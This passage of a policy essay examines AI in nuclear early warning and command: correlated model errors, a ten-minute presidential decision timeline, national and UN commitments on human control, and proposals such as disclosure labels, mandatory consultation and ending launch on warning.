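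Language models have more in common than those students did, because developers train them on much of the same text. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more closely correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

Two tools built on the same model are a poor check on each other. An ambiguous entry in a manifest may mislead both in the same way, even if they have different names, screens and instructions. Different models that search the same database can repeat the same false report, and different warning filters trained on the same simulated attacks can miss the same real attack. Torges calls the general principle containment, which includes avoiding a single vulnerability that all parts of a force share.

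Developers can measure how often two AI tools are wrong on the same test cases. If one tool is wrong on 2% of cases and the other on 3%, independent errors would coincide on about 6 of 10,000 cases. If they coincide on 100, the second tool is a much weaker check than it seems. The test covers only the kinds of case included in it, so it cannot show whether one forger could fool both tools. A person with a telephone and access to the original document is usually a better check on an AI tool than a second AI tool is.

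### What fits into ten minutes

The table applies the test to each method. The times for hotlines and for work on documents are estimates.

| Method | Time needed | Entry point it protects | What could still produce both pieces of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared and radar | 10 to 15 minutes after a launch from Russia | Sensor data | Forged data in both systems, or software that fuses them |
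| Raw data against the display | About a minute | Warning computers | A faulty sensor, or a filter ahead of the raw feed |
| Separate test system | None during an alert | Warning computers | A practice message sent over a live network |
| Hotline | Several minutes or more | Judgement of intentions | A government that is lying |
| Advance launch notice | Seconds, if it reached the crew | Judgement of intentions | A false notice that covers an attack |
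| Provenance record | Seconds, if one exists | Public images and video | A stolen key or a faulty camera |
| Detection software | Seconds to minutes | Public media and calls | A fake too good for both the software and the analyst |
| Labels and sources | Minutes to hours | AI-assisted reports | A forged original document |
| Blind second analyst | Minutes to hours | AI-assisted reports | A forged original document |
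| Second AI model | Seconds | Analysis software | Shared training data, model or database |

Suppose satellites report a launch from Russia and the president joins the call in the seventh minute. On Blair's timeline he must decide by the seventeenth, so he has ten minutes, which could go as follows.

| Minutes since launch | Check |
|---|---|
| 7 to 8 | Staff confirm that the call is genuine. An officer says which sensors have reported and which are working, and whether any exercise or announced launch is in progress. |
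| 8 to 10 | Two command posts compare the displays with raw data. Officers at separate posts write down their own judgements at the same time, in about 30 seconds. |
| 10 to 15 | The president hears the options while crews wait for the radars. A prepared message goes to the other government. |
| 15 to 17 | Officers report the infrared and radar results separately, with the coverage of each. The president asks whether anyone disagrees, then decides. |

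The first step matters because, by Blair's account, STRATCOM's commander might begin by calling the president directly, even on his mobile phone. The question at the end matters because other senior advisers sometimes fail to join the call in time, and those who do join speak only if the president asks for their views. The radar result is worth waiting for because, in the crisis example, the chance of attack fell from 90% to about 9% when working radars detected nothing.

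This schedule leaves no time to check a new video, a new intelligence report or an unfamiliar source. Staff must either check such items before the alarm or tell the president that they are unverified and leave them out of the calculation. Before the alarm, they must also distribute the codes, connect the raw feeds, pass on launch notices, draft the hotline message in both languages and list which sources draw on the same data. The schedule assumes a launch from Russia, and a missile from a submarine near the coast could land before the fifteenth minute.

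The seventeenth minute is a deadline only for missiles in silos. According to a separate article in War on the Rocks, planners allowed five minutes for the launch sequence, which left 25 minutes for everything else. On Blair's timeline, Russian warheads begin to land between the 27th and 30th minutes. American submarines begin firing between the 35th and 40th, and bombers based in the United States use their weapons 8 to 12 hours after the Russian launch.

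A president willing to rely on submarines and bombers could therefore wait at least ten minutes longer, until the first warheads should have landed. By then, the radars would have tracked a real attack for at least 12 minutes, detonation detectors would have shown whether anything had exploded, and Moscow would have had time to answer. The president would have no decision to make if nothing had exploded, and would otherwise know the attack was real, though at the loss of silos and perhaps much else.

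A government has this extra time only while its nuclear forces and its communications with them can survive an attack. Shaw and colleagues warn that commercial technology is making some nuclear forces easier to find and strike without nuclear weapons. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked five Russian air bases with drones launched from trucks parked nearby and reportedly hit bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. A government that expects to lose its retaliatory forces to such attacks has less reason to wait for radars to check a warning.

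## Laws and commitments on human judgement

Published laws and government commitments usually require only that a person make the final decision. They rarely require that person to check the information behind it, as a president does by waiting for radar evidence or a captain does by asking to see a ship's original manifest. Presidents and captains make such checks by choice or under military procedure. A president convinced by a false warning would still meet the legal requirement, because he would give the order himself. To protect against deception, a rule must also let the person check the information.

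### American policy and law

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by ..." on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise from the launch order back to the warning crews and briefers, so software could not send a warning to the president without a person handling it. But an officer who only copies a missile count from a screen into a briefing would satisfy the promise, because it does not cover what evidence people in the chain can see. The promise is only policy, so a later president can replace it without asking Congress.

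Officials have kept to similar language under President Trump. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told senators that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". He also said that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making". Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven in its early years, quotes this testimony in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*.

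Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025, *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence*, makes it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. President Biden signed the act in December 2024. The safeguards it lists are the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". These protect an order once the president has given it, but not the information on which he decides.

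In the same section Congress listed "early warning networks" among the areas where AI offers opportunities. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, published by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, interprets it as allowing AI in early warning while people keep the final authorisation. The provision has little legal force. A "sense of Congress" is an opinion, and the statement of policy uses "should" and creates no test, inspector or penalty. In 2023 Senator Ed Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others proposed a stronger bill, which would have banned spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. Congress did not pass that bill, and it also concerned launching rather than warning.

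The Pentagon's directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, covers autonomous weapons in general and requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test weapons realistically and build displays that trained operators can understand and that show the system's own condition, which gives operators some means of checking it. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The department exempts human-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden attack, which is how crews use Patriot and Aegis. In December 2024 the watch on the Gettysburg did not know that its friend-or-foe equipment was faulty, so requiring systems to report their condition evidently does not guarantee that the crew learns of a fault.

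The directive binds the department, but the defence secretary can change it. Since late 2023 the law has required him to tell Congress of any change within 30 days. Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 favours speed. It aims to put new commercial models into military hands within 30 days of their public release, and it set up a board that can waive internal requirements not imposed by law. Much of the Pentagon's testing regime consists of internal requirements. Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not do quite what its users intend. Eight months after the strategy, officials told CNN that no single rule defines how to verify AI-generated information.

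The American rules that do require a check are older and less visible. One, dual phenomenology, requires evidence from two kinds of sensor. Another, a SAC rule from 1980, requires comparing NORAD's data with the direct sensor reports. Commanders can revise these military procedures in secret, and the most detailed public text dates from 2011. The rules bind officers but not the president, who can lawfully order a launch before any radar has confirmed the attack.

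### What other governments have promised

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", though their countries agree on little else in this field. The statement is narrower than the Posture Review because it covers the decision but nothing that informs it. The two governments signed no treaty and arranged no inspections, and neither can examine the other's software. Shanahan calls the statement an inflection point but says it remains to be seen whether current or future administrations will follow through.

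After Trump met Xi in September 2026, the Trump administration also announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, which Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. If American forces had boarded the Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake, Washington could have used such a channel to explain the error. The channel would not have helped catch the error beforehand, because commanders do not tell the other side about a surprise boarding.

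Britain and France promise more than China does. In a 2022 paper for a United Nations conference, they and the United States promised human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Shanahan points out that the paper does not mention AI. He also found that the State Department put the same promise in the draft of its declaration on responsible military AI but then dropped it, leaving no reference to nuclear weapons in the final version.

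Russia's published doctrine, which President Putin revised in November 2024, allows Russia to consider nuclear use if it receives reliable information that ballistic missiles are attacking it or its allies, or that a massive wave of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones has crossed its border. Unusually, this makes the quality of a warning a formal condition for nuclear use. But the doctrine does not define "reliable" or specify who judges it, so a forger who deceived those people would have met the condition.

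China and India promise not to use nuclear weapons first, though India makes an exception for chemical and biological attacks. A government that waits for an attack to land does not need to judge a warning within minutes, so keeping this promise protects against false alarms better than any statement about human control. Other governments cannot verify the promise. Richter and Tom describe China moving towards a posture in which it would launch a counterstrike on warning, before the attack lands, and Chinese officials can call such a launch retaliation.

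North Korea's 2022 law provides for an automatic strike, the opposite of a promise of human control. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and Pakistan has published no full doctrine.

Since 2005, India and Pakistan have promised each other advance notice of ballistic missile tests, which helps them check warnings. The agreement does not cover cruise missiles, and on 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired one that landed in Pakistan. India explained publicly two days later, and Pakistan complained that it should have been told immediately. Nobody died and Pakistan did not retaliate, but in a crisis, a two-day wait for an explanation could have been far more dangerous.

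### Resolutions and conferences in 2025 and 2026

The broadest international text is UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, of 1 December 2025. In its preamble, the Assembly worries that AI could distort the environment in which leaders make decisions and shorten the time they have to decide. It also lists hallucinations and misleading outputs as possible causes of accidental nuclear use. In response, the Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, and urged nuclear states to publish policies that put this into practice.

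Oversight of the whole system is a broader demand than control over the final decision, but a government could argue that a duty officer watching the screen provides such oversight. General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) shows that this one had little support among the states it addressed.

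| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained | Nuclear-armed states voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command systems | 118 | 9 | 44 | United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea |
| AI in the military domain | 167 | 5 | 5 | United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea |

*Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, reports that every nuclear weapons state opposed the nuclear resolution or abstained. China did not vote against it, so China must have abstained, a year after affirming much the same principle with Biden. Britain and France opposed only the nuclear resolution, although it quotes their policy of human control, apparently with approval. Their votes are better evidence that they are reluctant to let other governments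 supervise nuclear forces than that they plan to automate them.

The Assembly put the subject on its agenda for 2026, but the main argument that year took place at the review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under this 1968 treaty, most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and five states promised to pursue disarmament. Its members meet roughly every five years and adopt a final document only by consensus. On 6 May the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a draft that called for effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times. Many governments supported this, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026), but several wanted him to apply it explicitly to decisions to use the weapons.

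Viet strengthened the text at first. His next draft named the risks of emerging technologies, "in particular artificial intelligence" (Arms Control Association, *Into the Final Week*), and the one after that asked for "full and effective" human control. On 21 May, he removed the wording on human control. Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, found in its place a single mention of "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies".

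Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, writes that Russia alone opposed the passage on AI in nuclear command. That fits Russia's votes at the General Assembly, but the United States and North Korea voted the same way there, so other governments may have been content to let Russia object. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, write that the five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the drafts. The wording made no difference in the end, since Viet announced on 22 May that he had no consensus, mainly because of a dispute between the United States and Iran over a sentence about Iran. It was the third review conference in a row to end without consensus, and the next is in 2031.

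UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November with an agreement to keep talking for up to two years. Around 100 countries had wanted regulation, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). On 4 December the 75 members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear states to ensure human control, and named AI in early warning systems as a danger. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. The declaration that most directly addresses AI in warning systems therefore does not bind the governments that would have to judge a nuclear warning.

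| Rule or statement | Must a person decide? | Must that person be able to check? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of sensor (American procedure) | Not its subject | Yes | Internal, and commanders can change it |
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Yes | Partly: people must help inform the president | Policy of one administration |
| Section 1638, 2024 | Yes, in carrying out the president's decisions | No | Statute without penalty or procedure |
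| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | "Appropriate" judgement | Partly: tests and clear displays | Binds the Pentagon |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Yes | No | Political statement |
| Russian doctrine, 2024 | Yes, the president | Information must be "reliable", undefined | National policy |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Yes | Partly: "oversight" of the systems | Not binding |
| Review conference drafts, 2026 | Yes, until 21 May | No | Never adopted |
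| Prohibition treaty declaration, 2026 | Yes | No, though it names early warning | Political, and no nuclear state takes part |

### The dispute over AI in early warning

Dumbacher, writing in Foreign Affairs in December 2025, would keep AI out of nuclear early warning. Much of the evidence on warning systems supports her. Developers could train and test the software only on simulated attacks, so nobody could know how it would perform in a real one. Human checks in the present system have caught every known false alarm. A simple ban is also easier to follow and to explain to an adversary than a rule that permits AI under certain conditions.

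Faster processing would also save little time. On Blair's timeline for an attack from Russia, warning teams report within three minutes of the first detection, so software that assessed the data instantly would save at most three of the 17 minutes before the president must decide. It could not make the radar evidence arrive sooner.

People who favour AI in warning networks, including the members of Congress who praised its promise, can answer that three minutes would lengthen a president's ten by nearly a third. Software might also judge sensor data better. Shanahan, who is wary of AI in nuclear matters, accepts that it could stabilise relations between nuclear states by detecting and tracking an adversary's forces more consistently. A crew that faces fewer spurious events has more attention for a real one. An officer who must judge satellite, radar and weather data together in three minutes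 will miss connections that a program would find.

However, a faster system does not guarantee that the president gets the extra minutes. An organisation can use it to decide sooner instead of thinking longer, and an enemy who expects this may feel obliged to hurry as well. Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, reports a warning at a forum in New York that AI in defence systems could leave leaders with less time. Whether leaders get less time or, as enthusiasts hope, more depends on whether a rule reserves the saved minutes for checking, and no published rule does.

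The two sides also mean different things by AI. Shanahan wrote in 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its nuclear command systems, while the Federation of American Scientists reports that simple forms already operate in American warning sensors. Both can be right if Shanahan had newer learning systems in mind. A ban on everything that sorts data automatically would remove filters that crews have relied on for decades. Some of the promised benefits need no machine learning either. An ordinary program, which engineers can inspect line by line, could calculate in advance when sunlight might cause a false alarm like that of 1983 and warn the crew to distrust alarms at those times.

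A compromise would let the software add an alarm or a comment but never remove a detection or hide the raw data. If it then failed to recognise a real attack, the crew would be no worse informed than before, provided they did not treat the absence of an alarm as an all-clear. The software would also produce false alarms. At the hypothetical rate of 1 in every 10,000 half-hours, it would add one about every seven months, which a warning centre that held seven routine conferences a day in 1980 could presumably handle. Dumbacher's exclusion would still be the safer rule for an air force that could not keep its crews from treating the absence of an alarm as an all-clear.

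Shanahan thinks the argument over early warning covers too little. His concern is false confidence in information that arises anywhere in the chain. Four developments worry him:

- errors that spread between connected systems, where a small fault in one model becomes a large one further along;
- AI in conventional sensors and intelligence systems, which can shape a leader's view of a crisis without the leader knowing it;
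- chatbots that staff use for ordinary analysis, whose output ends up in assessments that support nuclear planning;
- AI agents, programs that act across networks with little supervision.

Bayes' rule shows why Shanahan is right to look beyond the sensors. If a false AI-written intelligence report persuaded officers they were in a crisis, any alarm would seem far more likely to be real, even if Dumbacher's rule had kept AI out of every warning computer. Shanahan could cite no case when he published this argument in September 2025. The report on the Chinese ship a year later came close to what he had described, since commanders did not know that a chatbot outside the nuclear system had produced the finding.

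The weakness in his position is its breadth. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and he wants officials to assess them all, along with every neighbouring conventional system and the ways they affect each other. He concedes that no simulation can capture all of this in a real crisis. But he suggests ranking the possible influences from the most likely to the most dangerous, which would at least give officials a place to start.

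### Proposals and the incidents they address

Shanahan's most practical proposal is for leaders to require explicit disclosure of any generative AI used in assessments that support nuclear options. The ship incident suggests this would help, because a label might have prompted officials to examine the report hours or days earlier. Disclosure would not have protected the school in Minab, where the false entry was a human record that nobody had corrected.

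Labels on AI-assisted reports also become less useful as AI use becomes more common. Suppose that analysts write 2,000 reports and use AI for half of them, and that serious errors occur in 2% of the AI-assisted reports and 1% of the others. An officer who checks only the labelled reports reads half of the total and finds 20 of the 30 errors. If analysts use AI for 1,900 of the reports, the officer finds 38 of 39 errors but has to check 95% of the reports. A more useful label would state what the software did and whether a named person had opened the original source. Analysts might resist this label because it can make a sound report look second-rate, and some would leave it off.

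The Federation of American Scientists' main proposal is to require risk assessments before adoption, but the false alarm of 1979 shows that recognising a risk is not enough. NORAD's officers already knew the risk of testing software on live computers, but they got a separate test system only after the false alarm. An assessment therefore protects people only if the assessor can stop the system or release funds. An assessor with that power could probably also have prevented the worst of the June 1980 false alarms by asking why routine test messages had the same format as an attack warning.

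The time an assessment takes is a fair objection to assessing drafting and logistics tools, where mistakes do little harm, but a weak one for warning centres, whose crews do not need a model released last month. If an assessment takes six months and developers release a better model every three, assessors will always be two models behind. The department must then use either old software or software that nobody has assessed, and Hegseth's strategy favours the newest models.

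A rule that gives staff *time to validate intelligence* would help most with decisions outside nuclear warning. A commander could not board, seize or strike anything until someone had traced the central claim to its original source. Delay matters little with a merchant ship, because a freighter at 15 knots covers 90 nautical miles in six hours and aircraft can follow it. The usual objection, that targets escape, applies to mobile missile launchers and commanders at a meeting but not to buildings. Planners list fixed targets before a war begins, so staff could have validated the entry for the school at any time in the years after the wall went up, without slowing decisions on the day.

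A captain under missile attack cannot trace a report to its source, and neither can a president with ten minutes to decide. For them, the rule has to mean that advisers leave out unvalidated reports. Officers may find this hard to accept, because even a true report that arrived late would be ignored until somebody confirmed it. In 1941, American officials would have wanted any news of Japan's carriers. A more sensible rule would let unconfirmed intelligence justify reversible steps, such as raising an alert, but forbid its use for a launch.

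*Mandatory consultation* would oblige a president to speak to particular people before ordering a nuclear strike. Several American proposals would require this only for a first strike. In 2017 Lieu and Markey introduced a bill that required Congress to declare war before any first use, which it defined as a strike made without the president determining that the enemy had already launched. A president deceived by a false alarm would have determined that the enemy had launched, so the bill would not have applied. To guard against deception, a consultation rule has to cover retaliation as well.

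It also matters whom the president consults. SAC's officers in June 1980, and Trump when he saw the fake burning carrier, got correct answers by telephoning someone who had separate evidence. Ten ministers who have heard the same briefing can add judgement but no evidence. The rule should name an officer who can see the raw sensor reports and require the president to hear from that officer directly.

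The objection from deterrence is that an enemy might kill the people whom the president must consult, or hope that one of them would refuse. If they had no veto, a refusal could not stop the president. In case they are killed, the law could let the duty to consult lapse when nobody answers within, say, two minutes. But the president would then be deciding with the least information, and his lines might be down because of a broken circuit rather than an attack. A longer list of qualified officers at separate posts would reduce the chance that nobody answers.

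*Ending launch on warning* would have made the most difference in the nuclear incidents. The alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 would still have happened, but no leader could have answered them with missiles. A president who will not launch until a weapon has detonated cannot be tricked into starting a war by a false attack. Planted doubt about a real attack cannot stop the president from retaliating either, because the decision does not depend on believing the warning. Bombers could still take off on warning, since they can be recalled. The policy would not cover warships, air-defence batteries or target lists.

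If the attack is real, a president who waits would lose the land-based missiles. The Federation of American Scientists estimated in 2025 that these carried about 400 of the roughly 1,670 warheads on deployed American long-range forces, or about a quarter. An attacker would need hundreds of warheads to destroy them, because the silos are hardened and far apart. Five missiles, the number reported to Petrov, would not threaten the silos, so a president would lose almost nothing by resisting the pressure to fire. A government that kept the option of firing on warning could still limit it to a very large attack confirmed by both kinds of sensor. A forger would then have to fake hundreds of warheads in two systems at once.

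Defenders of the option argue that it deters attack because an enemy must assume that the silos will be empty when its warheads arrive. They add that a promise to wait would reassure nobody, since other governments cannot see whether the plans and training have changed. Viet's drafts showed how reluctant nuclear states are to take even smaller steps. Elbahtimy records that one draft urged them to keep the "lowest feasible levels of alert" and that the next only invited them to "explore voluntary measures".

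The deterrence argument is much weaker while submarines can survive a first strike and retaliate. According to Shanahan, it would become stronger if AI allowed a country to find submarines and mobile launchers reliably, because their owners could no longer count on having any left after a first strike and would have more reason to fire early. A government that wants its rivals to wait before launching therefore has an interest in limiting its own ability to track their submarines, though no navy has offered to do so.
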